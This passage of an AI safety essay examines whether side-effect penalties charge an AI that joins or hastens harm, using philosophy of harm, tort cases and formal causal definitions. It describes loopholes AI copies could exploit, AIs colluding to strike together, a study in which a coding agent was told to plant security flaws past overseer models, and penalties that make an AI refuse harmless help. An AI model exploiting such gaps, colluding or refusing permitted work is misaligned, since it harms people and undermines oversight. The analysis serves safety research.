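*A Defense of the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm* (2012) answers five objections to the comparative account, and others have tried to improve it. Thieme, in *The question‐centered account of harm and benefit*, thinks it is wrong to judge every act by the same criterion, when only some of the alternatives are relevant to the question a situation raises. A designer likewise has to choose a relevant alternative when deciding what should stand in for the noop. Immerman, in *The Worse Than Nothing Account of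 Harm and the Preemption Problem*, defends a version that he says solves the problem of pre-emption. Its name alone is no reason for a designer to expect it to help, since a side-effect penalty already compares each act with doing nothing and still assigns no penalty to joining in.

The rival causal account seems more promising for this purpose. It says that an event harms a person if it causes them to be worse off. *What it means for an event to harm* defends a variant with a "historical baseline", which compares the person's condition with how they were before. This is close to the initial-state baseline, but it adds a causal requirement. The initial-state baseline penalizes the AI equally for striking and for watching. If the penalty also required that the AI had caused the loss, it would be 1 for striking and 0 for watching. It is then difficult to say what counts as causing the loss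 when either blow was enough.

There is no consensus for a designer to adopt. *The New Challenge of Preemption and Overdetermination* (2026) argues that the debate has overlooked the true significance of these cases, and uses them to raise a further challenge.

### Accepting the result

Glover takes the least popular position. According to Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a teaching summary of his paper, he accepts that an act that truly makes no difference is not wrong, but he mostly tries to show that such acts are rarer than people think.

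In Glover's best-known example, a hundred armed bandits raid a village and each steals one villager's lunch. They come to doubt that this is moral, so on the next raid each bandit instead takes one bean from each of the hundred plates, which hold a hundred beans each. Nobody can notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit believes he has harmed nobody, although the villagers go as hungry as before. Glover replies with a principle of divisibility, which holds that when harm is a matter of degree, each person is responsible for his fraction of it. Each bandit is therefore still responsible for the loss of one lunch.

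Whether a side-effect penalty applies to each of Glover's bandits depends on what the designer measures. If the measure counts beans, each bandit's inaction baseline has one bean left on every plate, so his penalty is a hundred beans, or one lunch. If the measure counts lunches, and a plate stops being a lunch when half of it is gone, the other ninety-nine bandits have already ruined every lunch in the baseline, so his penalty is zero. Finer measurement would therefore remove the excuse for pollution or for overloading a power supply. The excuse would remain when two hammers are about to hit the same vase, because a vase is either whole or broken. Glover also limits the principle to harms of degree and treats sharp thresholds, such as winning an election, differently.

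He answers the scientist mainly by pointing to side effects. If the scientist refused, he could do more useful research, and his refusal might slightly lower the standing of weapons work among his colleagues. Effects can also feed on themselves, as when a party loses votes because it has been losing votes. Inaction rollouts would penalize an AI for consequences like these if its model predicted them and its measure included them, as in the case of the vandal who is encouraged by having company.

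But Glover admits that side effects don't always favor refusing the job. He imagines an obscure scientist with a large family to feed and almost no chance of other work. If this man refuses, nobody will notice and his family will suffer. Glover's position requires him to say that taking the job may be acceptable in this case, and readers who find that intolerable have a reason to reject line 1.

### "He was about to die anyway"

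Someone who hastens a harm needs a different excuse, because the act did make a difference, even if only a brief one. A person who kills somebody with ten minutes to live has still killed him. Every killing takes away a limited amount of time, since everyone dies eventually. If taking very little time didn't count as killing, there would have to be a minimum number of minutes that did, and it is hard to see what could determine that number.

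Parfit separates killing from harming. In another version of the poisoning, Y kills the man painlessly a few minutes before the poison would have killed him, and saves nobody by doing so. Parfit says Y doesn't harm the man, because escaping a painful death outweighs losing a few minutes of life. He still thinks Y acts wrongly, because Y is one of two people who together harm the man. In the version where Y kills the man to save someone else, Parfit thinks it is morally irrelevant that Y kills him.

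Many people would resist that last step. The dying man may have wanted his last few minutes to call his daughter, and nobody asked him. How much life he loses seems to matter, and that depends on how long he had left. But it also seems to matter that somebody took it without his agreement, whether he had ten minutes left or ten years.

A penalty that grows with lead time measures only the amount lost. Suppose each step is one year, $\gamma = 0.99$, and each life counts as one unit. Killing a woman of twenty with sixty years left then gives a penalty of $1-0.99^{60}$, or 0.45. Killing a woman of ninety with five years left gives 0.049, about a ninth as much, but few people would call the second murder a ninth as bad. Apart from the discount, the formula also values every step equally, although someone's last hour may matter more to them than an ordinary one.

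For a vase, lead time is a much better guide. If a wrecking ball will destroy the house in a minute, an owner who loses the vase now loses one minute of having it. He may also lose his last chance to run in and fetch it, and attainable utility counts that loss when the AI could have rescued the vase itself.

### Two fires and a falling boy

Courts have had to decide both kinds of case. Owen (1927), in *191 Wis. 610*, wrote the Wisconsin Supreme Court's opinion in a case about two fires. Sparks from a railway's locomotive had started one, and the origin of the other was unknown. The fires met 940 feet north of the plaintiff's property and then destroyed it, as either would have done alone.

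The court held the railway liable for the entire loss. An inaction baseline would have given it no penalty, because the property would have burned with or without the locomotive's sparks. Owen reasoned that nobody could divide the damage between the fires, and that if each wrongdoer could plead the other's wrong as a defence, both would escape liability and the innocent owner would bear the loss. He quoted a legal writer who compared the situation to two people each inflicting a fatal gunshot wound, and who called it "childish casuistry" to debate which was innocent because the other was guilty.

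Owen's rule has limits. He was not inclined to criticise the doctrine that excuses a railway whose fire merges with one started by lightning, and he thought a small fire might also lose its identity in a raging forest fire. But the railway would have had to prove something of this kind. Owen refused to follow an earlier Wisconsin decision that had excused a railway because nobody could say who started the other fire, since there was no reason to think the unexplained fire was natural.

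So who pays can depend on how the other fire started. Under an inaction baseline, though, the penalty is the same whether a vandal or lightning started it.

The falling boy is a case of hastening. In the New Hampshire Supreme Court's *Dillon v. Twin State Gas & Elec. Co.* (1932), a fourteen-year-old boy was sitting on a girder about nineteen feet above the floor of a bridge. He lost his balance, grabbed an electric company's wire to save himself and died of the shock. The wires usually carried no current in the daytime but were live that day.

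The company asked the court to end the case without a jury's verdict, but the court refused because a jury had to decide what the fall would have done to the boy. The damages depended on the answer, according to Casebriefs' *Dillon v. Twin State Gas & Elec. Co*, a summary for law students. If the fall would have killed him, the company owed only for any suffering the shock caused, because the life he had left was too short to be worth money. If it would have crippled him, the company owed what a crippled boy could have earned.

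This is close to the penalty that inaction rollouts give. With one-second steps and $\gamma = 0.99$, the penalty for the death of a boy who had only a second or two to live is 0.01 or 0.02. If he would otherwise have survived with, say, three tenths of his former prospects, a measure that counted partial losses would give a penalty of about 0.3.

Courts also discount damages for probability. In *Lancaster v. Norfolk and Western Railway Company*, Posner (1985) considered a railway mechanic who developed schizophrenia after his supervisors repeatedly assaulted him. Citing Dillon, Posner said that a jury should multiply the damages by the probability that the man would otherwise have lived a normal life. If the jury had found a 40% chance that something else would have triggered the illness, the \$850,000 award would have dropped to \$510,000. The full award stood because the railway had neither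 proposed a correct jury instruction nor offered evidence for such a calculation. The stepwise baseline's penalty of $1-p$ includes the same discount.

But Posner's discount covers only injuries that would have come from a "nonliable cause", meaning one for which no one has to pay. That fits Owen's distinction between lightning and a second wrongdoer.

| What would have done the damage anyway | What the defendant pays | Charge with an inaction baseline |
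|---|---|---|
| Another person's fire, arriving at the same time | The whole loss | 0 |
| A fire started by lightning | Probably nothing | 0 |
| A fall that kills seconds later | Nothing for the lost years | 0.01 to 0.02, with rollouts |
| An illness that might have come anyway | The loss times $1-p$ | $1-p$ |

Lead time can be hard to establish in court too. In *Follett v. Jones*, as summarized by Casebriefs, a man with terminal lung cancer died seventeen days after a car crash. An expert said the crash had hastened his death, and the jury awarded damages. The driver objected that nobody had shown how much sooner the man had died. An AI's forecast always gives a figure for lead time, whether or not the evidence supports one.

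The penalty matches the law only on compensation. A civil court decides first whether the defendant is liable and then how much life the victim lost. Under criminal law, someone who shortens a dying person's life has generally still killed them. A penalty has to combine liability and loss in one number, so it can't distinguish a small loss from a minor wrong.

### Shaping behaviour without assigning blame

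A designer can reply that none of this matters, because the penalty is meant to influence what the AI does. A penalty of zero means only that holding back would not have saved the vase, so there was nothing to gain by discouraging the blow, and it isn't a finding that the AI is innocent. Courts also have practical aims. In Dillon, the court was discussing trespassers when it described the law's objective as the adjustment "best adapted to secure proper conduct from all".

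The reply has force when every option does some damage. Suppose a robot can leave a burning building only by knocking over one of two vases, and the fire will destroy one of them but can't reach the other. If the penalty for breaking either vase were the same, the robot would have no reason to prefer breaking the doomed one. An inaction baseline gives it that reason, which saves the other vase. By Parfit's way of counting, the fifth rescuer should likewise go to the ten people who need him.

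This excuse works less well when many AIs can use it. Glover reports an argument by the philosopher David Lyons that asking "What if everyone did that?" adds nothing. Lyons argues that a full description of the scientist's act has to mention that someone else would take the job, and that asking about everyone who acts under that description gives the same answer as asking about him alone. This is plausible for a lone scientist, but the designer of an AI is choosing a rule that every copy will follow.

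Suppose copies of one AI queue for a destructive job. The job carries a reward of 1, the penalty for the damage is 10 after multiplying by $\beta$, and a copy that refuses passes the offer to the next in line. If the queue has a known end, the last copy refuses because nobody would do the damage in its place. The copy before it predicts this and refuses too, and so on back to the front. The excuse therefore works only if there is always another copy in line. Suppose instead that after each refusal another copy gets the offer with probability $q$, and that the others would accept. Ignoring the short delay, the penalty for taking the job is $10(1-q)$, which is less than the reward whenever $q$ is above 0.9. Each copy correctly predicts that another would do the damage, but only because they all follow the same rule. If the designer set a penalty of 10 for taking part, regardless of who else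 would have done so, every copy would refuse and there would be no damage.

Two AIs that can talk to each other make this worse. Neither is penalized if both strike the same vase, so they have a reason to agree on it in advance. A stepwise baseline without rollouts wouldn't penalize the agreement either. Parfit argues that someone who does the best he can, given what others do, may still act wrongly if he could have persuaded the group to do something better. Here, each AI has an incentive to persuade the other to join in the harm. Owen's worry that two wrongdoers would excuse each other therefore concerns incentives as much as fairness.

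The free pass also rewards convenient forecasts. According to Pomona College's summary, Glover's paper ends with a warning that people who believed in the excuse would use specious versions of it to rationalise terrible behaviour. An AI whose own model supplies $p$ can make the same mistake without intending to deceive. Owen made the railway prove that the other fire was natural, whereas a penalty based on the AI's own estimate requires no proof.

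Whoever deploys the AI may have a financial reason to want a higher side-effect penalty. If a court followed Owen, the owner of a robot that carelessly helped a vandal break a vase could owe the vase's full price, even though the robot had been trained with a side-effect penalty that added nothing for the blow.

When the harm is to people, the small penalty for hastening it is more alarming than the zero penalty for joining in, because it applies over a longer period. Suppose a hospital robot's penalty for killing a patient who would otherwise live indefinitely is 1,000. With one-hour steps and $\gamma = 0.99$, the penalty for killing a patient who has six hours left is 58.5, so a reward of 60 for freeing the bed would outweigh it. Raising $\beta$ only increases the reward needed to outweigh the penalty. A designer who knows that the robot must not kill patients should forbid it directly,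 and use the side-effect penalty for harms nobody thought to list, such as broken vases.

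## Could a penalty be built that charges an accomplice?

An AI that joins in receives no larger a penalty than a bystander, because joining in and standing by leave the room in the same state. If the second wrongdoer should be penalized, as Owen thinks, the penalty must depend on more than the state of the room.

The charges below again use one unit per vase, truncated differences and $\gamma = 0.99$. Each charge is a discounted total, scaled so that losing a vase permanently counts as 1.

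### A better default than doing nothing

Several researchers would replace the noop with a more sensible default, such as Krakovna's fail-safe driving policy or the simpler trained policy Turner suggested in a comment on Krakovna's post. Lindner and colleagues consider a policy that experts know to be safe, but warn that designing one takes time and is not always feasible.

In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) leave the choice of default to whoever is asking about harm. They describe a doctor and a passer-by who each fail to treat a patient who then dies. Clinical guidelines require the doctor to give the treatment, so treatment is her default and her inaction counts as harm. The passer-by has no duty of care, so his default is to do nothing and he causes no harm. On this approach, a robot that has replaced a lifeguard would be in the doctor's position.

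Suppose a museum robot's default is to block vandals. The vase is then whole in the baseline, and a robot that joins in breaking it gets a penalty of 1. But a robot that only watches gets the same penalty, so the extra penalty for joining in is still zero. The new default does give the robot a reason to stop the vandal, since blocking him ten steps before he strikes reduces its penalty by 0.90. If the robot can't stop him, or has decided not to, the penalty gives it no reason to avoid joining in.

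### Removing the vandal

The designer could instead use a baseline in which neither the AI nor the vandal acts. The vase survives in that baseline, so the joiner receives a penalty of 1. The bystander again receives the same penalty, because the vase is actually broken in both cases.

To separate them, the designer has to remove the vandal from both sides of the comparison. Let $s^{a,v}$ be the state that results when the AI takes action $a$ and everyone else takes action $v$. An ordinary inaction baseline gives $d(s^{a,v}; s^{\varnothing,v})$. The repaired penalty is

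$$D(a) = d\big(s^{a,\varnothing};\, s^{\varnothing,\varnothing}\big)$$

This is the damage the AI would have done alone. The AI now gets a penalty of 1 for joining in and 0 for standing by. It also gets a penalty of 1 for breaking the vase early, however soon the vandal would have arrived. It gets no penalty for stopping him, even if the penalty uses absolute differences, because there is nobody to stop in either simulation.

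The repair fails when the harm requires the AI's help. If a statue falls only when the AI and the vandal both push, the AI's push doesn't topple it in a simulation without the vandal, so the AI receives no penalty. The ordinary baseline would have penalized it for the whole statue. Armstrong and Levinstein's two AIs use the same gap to aim their laser. An AI that talks the vandal into breaking the second vase also receives no penalty, because the simulation leaves him out.

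Removing other people also removes the work they do to keep things safe. Suppose a nurse keeps a patient alive by giving him a drug every hour. Without her, he dies within hours in both simulations, so an AI that poisons him is penalized only for the loss of those few hours.

The program also needs a rule for what counts as an agent. If it removes vandals but not fires, an AI that adds to a fire is not penalized. It is unclear how the program should treat a fire that an arsonist lit an hour ago, or a conveyor belt run by software. If it removes every outside process, the belt stops, and an AI can put a vase on it without being penalized for the fall.

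A designer might compute the charge both with and without the other agents and use the larger figure. That would cover two hammers hitting a vase that either would break, as well as two pushes that are both needed. It would still miss a case where the AI and two vandals all push a statue that any two of them could topple. The statue would fall without the AI's push if both vandals were present, and the AI could not topple it alone. The AI's push changes the outcome only in a simulation with exactly one vandal, so the program has to try different groups of agents.

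### Sharing the charge

The computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a degree of responsibility that assigns responsibility to accomplices. An agent's responsibility is $1/(k+1)$, where $k$ is the smallest number of changes to what others did that would make the outcome depend on the agent's act. In an 11–0 vote, five other voters would have to switch sides for one person's vote to decide the result, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6. In a 6–5 vote, each of the six voters in the majority has a responsibility of 1.

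The Shapley value, from game theory, divides a total among the members of a group. The members join one at a time, and each receives the change that their arrival makes, averaged over every possible order. Turner guessed in 2018 that a neat way to separate an AI's effects from a human's, if one existed, might use something equivalent to it. For an AI and $k$ others, the AI's share is

$$\phi = \frac{1}{(k+1)!}\sum_{\text{orders}} \big[L(B \cup \{\text{AI}\}) - L(B)\big]$$

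where $B$ is the set of agents who join before the AI and $L$ is the loss that a set of agents would cause.

The two rules give an accomplice the same penalty. Suppose $k$ others are striking the vase and any one blow is enough to break it. All $k$ would have to hold back before the AI's blow made a difference, so the AI's degree of responsibility is $1/(k+1)$. Under the Shapley value, the first striker to arrive breaks the vase, and the AI is first in $1/(k+1)$ of the possible orders. With one vandal, the AI's penalty is 0.5 under either rule, and a bystander's is zero.

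Sharing also raises the charge for speeding damage up. If the AI breaks the vase $n$ steps early, it is solely responsible for the first $n$ steps and half responsible for the rest, which gives

$$(1-\gamma^n) + \tfrac{1}{2}\gamma^n = 1-\tfrac{1}{2}\gamma^n$$

For ten steps this is 0.55, compared with 0.096 under discounted rollouts. The hospital robot's penalty for killing a patient with six hours left would rise from 58.5 to 529, well above its reward of 60 for freeing the bed. But this holds only if the program counts the disease as one of the agents. If it counts only people and machines, the penalty stays at 58.5.

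The rules give different results when every push is needed. Suppose the vandal's push would fall just short without the AI's. The AI's degree of responsibility is 1, because the outcome already depends on its push, but the Shapley value assigns it only half the loss. With $\beta = 10$ and a reward of 6 for pushing, an ordinary inaction baseline would penalize the AI by 10, so it would hold back and the statue would stand. The Shapley value reduces the penalty to 5, so the AI pushes and the statue falls.

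The Shapley value can also reward interference. An AI that blocks the vandal ten steps before he strikes changes nothing if it joins before him, and prevents a loss of 0.90 if it joins after him. Its share is the average over the two orders, −0.45, and it would earn the same credit for taking a diner's sushi. The designer can avoid this by counting only the orders in which the AI makes things worse.

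Under both rules, an accomplice's penalty shrinks as the crowd grows. With $\beta = 10$ and ten other strikers, the AI's penalty is 10/11, or about 0.91, so it will strike for a reward of 1. If all eleven strikers are copies of the same AI, each receives a reward of 1 and a penalty of 0.91, although none would have struck alone. The penalty also depends on how the program counts the crowd. If it treats the ten others as a single gang, the AI's share rises to one half. Computing the Shapley value also becomes slow, since ten potentially relevant agents require about a thousand simulations for each action.

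### Definitions based on causes

Two groups of researchers have turned philosophers' accounts of harm into formulas that a program could use.

Richens and colleagues define the harm of an action as the expected amount by which the person would have been better off under the default action, ignoring cases where they would have been worse off. Their AI maximises the person's utility minus $\lambda$ times this harm. The formula closely resembles a side-effect penalty with truncated differences, but it measures what the person values instead of what the AI can reach. It also uses the same random draws for the action and the default action.

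This definition leaves out harm that would have happened anyway, as their opening example shows. A disease kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the others, while treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the rest. Four in five patients survive under either treatment, and the harm is 0 for the first and 0.1 for the second. Treatment 2 kills 20% of patients, but half of them would have died of the disease, so their deaths don't count. Likewise, an AI that joins in with a vandal does no harm by this definition if the default is to do nothing.

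The paper also has a version that follows only some of the routes from an action to its outcome. For example, Alice robs Bob of his golf clubs a moment before Eve would have done so. Bob would have lost them either way, so the total harm is zero. To find the direct harm, Richens and colleagues keep Eve's behavior fixed at what she actually did, which was nothing. Bob would then have kept his clubs if Alice had left him alone, so Alice harmed him.

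In the vase example, this version penalizes an AI in full for striking early if the vandal then has nothing left to break, but not for striking at the same moment as the vandal. In that case the vandal did strike, so holding his actions fixed means the vase breaks with or without the AI. An AI would therefore learn to wait for the vandal, because the penalty is 1 for striking a step early and 0 for striking when he does.

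Someone also has to choose between direct and total harm in each case. Richens and colleagues describe two cases with the same causal model. In one, Alice steals \$1 from Bob, which prevents Eve from stealing \$2. In the other, Alice shoots Bob painlessly before Eve can torture him to death. The researchers use direct harm for the theft and total harm for the shooting.

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, use a more systematic test for causes. An event causes an outcome if changing the event would have changed the outcome while some set of other facts stayed as they actually were. A cause can be a combination of events, but it can't include unnecessary ones. An event harms a person if it causes an outcome worse than some default level of wellbeing, and an alternative would have led to a better outcome.

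One of their examples is a military drone that mistakes a refugee camp for a rebel one and bombs it, shortly before rebels would have killed everyone there. A penalty with rollouts would charge the drone very little, but under this definition the drone harmed the refugees. Because the refugees were already dead, the rebels in fact killed nobody. If that fact is held fixed, the refugees would have lived without the bomb.

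Beckers and colleagues do not work out the case of two simultaneous blows, but the answer follows from their definition. The only other relevant fact is that the vandal struck, and his blow breaks the vase whatever the AI does, so the AI's blow is not a cause by itself. The two blows together are a cause, because the vase would have survived if neither had landed. The AI's blow is therefore part of a cause. A designer could penalize the AI for any act that is part of a cause, and the penalty for joining in would then be 1.

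This rule has the same gap as Parfit's group test if the AI strikes only because the vandal does and the causal model includes that fact. The vandal's blow is then a complete cause by itself, so the AI receives no penalty. To close the gap, the designer has to leave the AI's reasons out of the model and treat its choice as given.

The result also depends on which alternatives the model contains. If the AI could have stopped the vandal, both joining in and standing by led to a worse outcome than stopping him would have, so both count as harm and the extra penalty for joining in is again zero. Distinguishing joining in from standing by requires a comparison with the noop alone.

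Richens and colleagues object that the definition finds harm too easily. In their example, an officer decides not to rescue a drowning soldier, and an enemy sharpshooter kills the soldier. If the officer had tried, a second sharpshooter would have killed him instead. The definition allows us to hold fixed the fact that the second sharpshooter did not shoot, so the officer counts as having harmed the soldier, even though no rescue could have worked. They also point out that checking every combination of facts is impractical in large models. Beckers and colleagues accept that the general problem is intractable but expect models of harm to be small.

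The table gives the penalty for each act minus the penalty for standing by. The vandal strikes at once in the first column and is ten steps away in the columns for speeding up and stopping. The entries for causal definitions compare each act with the noop.

| Penalty | Join in | Speed up | Add | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noop baseline, or total harm | 0 | 0.10 | 1 | 0 |
| Default policy that stops the vandal | 0 | 0.10 | 1 | −0.90 |
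| Vandal removed from the baseline only | 0 | 0.10 | 1 | −0.90 |
| Vandal removed from both sides | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Degree of responsibility | 0.5 | 0.55 | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 0.5 | 0.55 | 1 | −0.45 |
| Direct harm | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Part of a cause, AI's choice treated as given | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* estimates the harm in each recorded decision, subtracts a harm penalty from the recorded outcome, and then trains a policy on the adjusted data with a standard algorithm. In simulations, this reduced harm while keeping outcomes relatively good. If its reference action is doing nothing, the method would not penalize an accomplice either.

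### Asking overseers about the act

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* takes a different route, although it does not set out to solve this problem. It keeps the form of attainable utility but replaces the auxiliary goals with scores from a panel of "overseers", which can be smaller language models or any other programs that produce a number. The penalty for action $a$ in state $s$ is

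$$\Delta(s,a) = \sum_i \big|q_i(s,a) - q_i(s,a_0)\big|$$

where $q_i$ is the score from overseer $i$ and $a_0$ is a cautious baseline action. This can be a noop. In the paper's text-based games, which have no noop, it is the available action with the fewest ethical violations. To hold violations to a target rate, the program raises the weight on the penalty after each one and lowers it slightly otherwise.

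The main test used 300 real software problems. A coding agent wrote three patches for each, and about half the time the researchers secretly told it to put a security flaw in the most thorough one. Ten weaker models scored the patches, and the least thorough patch was the baseline. Without a penalty, flawed patches got through in 55% of cases. With the penalty, the rate was 5.0% for a target of 5% and 9.7% for a target of 10%.

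The gain in safety greatly reduced performance. At the 5% target the system solved 14.3% of the problems, compared with 29.0% without a penalty and 12.0% if it always chose the baseline patch. The loss was smaller in one of the games, where a 10% target cut violations from 21.5% to 10.9% and lowered average reward only from 54 to 49.

None of these tests involves joining in, but we can use the formula to work out what would happen. An overseer scores the proposed action, so it can give a low score to the AI swinging a hammer at somebody's vase even if the vase would break anyway. Suppose ten overseers each give striking the vase 0.1 and doing nothing 0.5. With the noop as the baseline, the AI's penalty is 4 for joining in and 0 for doing nothing. If the overseers score only the final state of the room, they give both acts the same score, and joining in again carries no penalty.

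In that case the paper's guarantee doesn't apply, because its proof assumes that every action other than the baseline gets a penalty above zero. If joining in is worth 1 more to the AI than doing nothing and the overseers' scores differ by 0.1 in total, the penalty's weight has to reach 10 to deter the AI from joining in. If the scores don't differ, no weight can deter it.

The result also depends on what the record counts as a violation. If it counts only damage beyond the default, joining in harm already under way is never recorded, and the weight falls a little each time the AI does it. The games use a list of violations that includes stealing and vandalism, so smashing a doomed vase could still count.

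As usual, absolute differences penalize rescues too. If the same overseers give stopping the vandal a score of 0.9, the penalty for stopping him is 4, the same as for joining in. One variant in the paper uses the action with the highest average score as the baseline. The penalty would then be 0 for stopping the vandal, 4 for standing by and 8 for joining in. In the coding task, this variant came within a percentage point of its 10% target.

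That ordering comes from the overseers' judgement and is only as good as that judgement. Richens and colleagues prove a related limit on any fixed score that depends only on the situation, the action and the outcome. Under mild conditions, the world can change so that the highest-scoring action is needlessly harmful, and retraining the AI on the same score does not help. A panel that objects to hammers could therefore miss harm from an action that used to be safe, so the designer would still need a comparison with what would otherwise have happened.

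### Helping with a harmless job

A penalty that charges accomplices also charges helpers. Suppose a gardener is pulling down a dead tree in his own garden, and an AI takes hold of the rope at the same moment. His pull would have been enough by itself, and the loss of the tree is irreversible. An ordinary inaction baseline correctly doesn't charge the AI. If the program removes the gardener from both sides of the comparison, it charges the AI as if the AI had pulled the tree down alone. If the program shares the charge between them, it charges the AI half.

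With $\beta = 10$ and a reward of 6 for helping, the AI refuses under the full charge. Under the half charge it helps the gardener, but it would also help the vandal for the same reward. The two cases have the same structure, so no choice of $\beta$ can separate them.

Exempting an AI from the penalty when it joins in is often useful, because people usually have good reasons for what they are about to do. Someone who is already shredding old papers, cracking eggs or knocking down a shed has probably decided that those things can be destroyed. An AI penalized for its share of the destruction would be slowest to help with jobs like these. Overseers could do better if they knew that the gardener owns the tree and the vandal doesn't own the vase, but someone would have to give them that information and make sure they use it.
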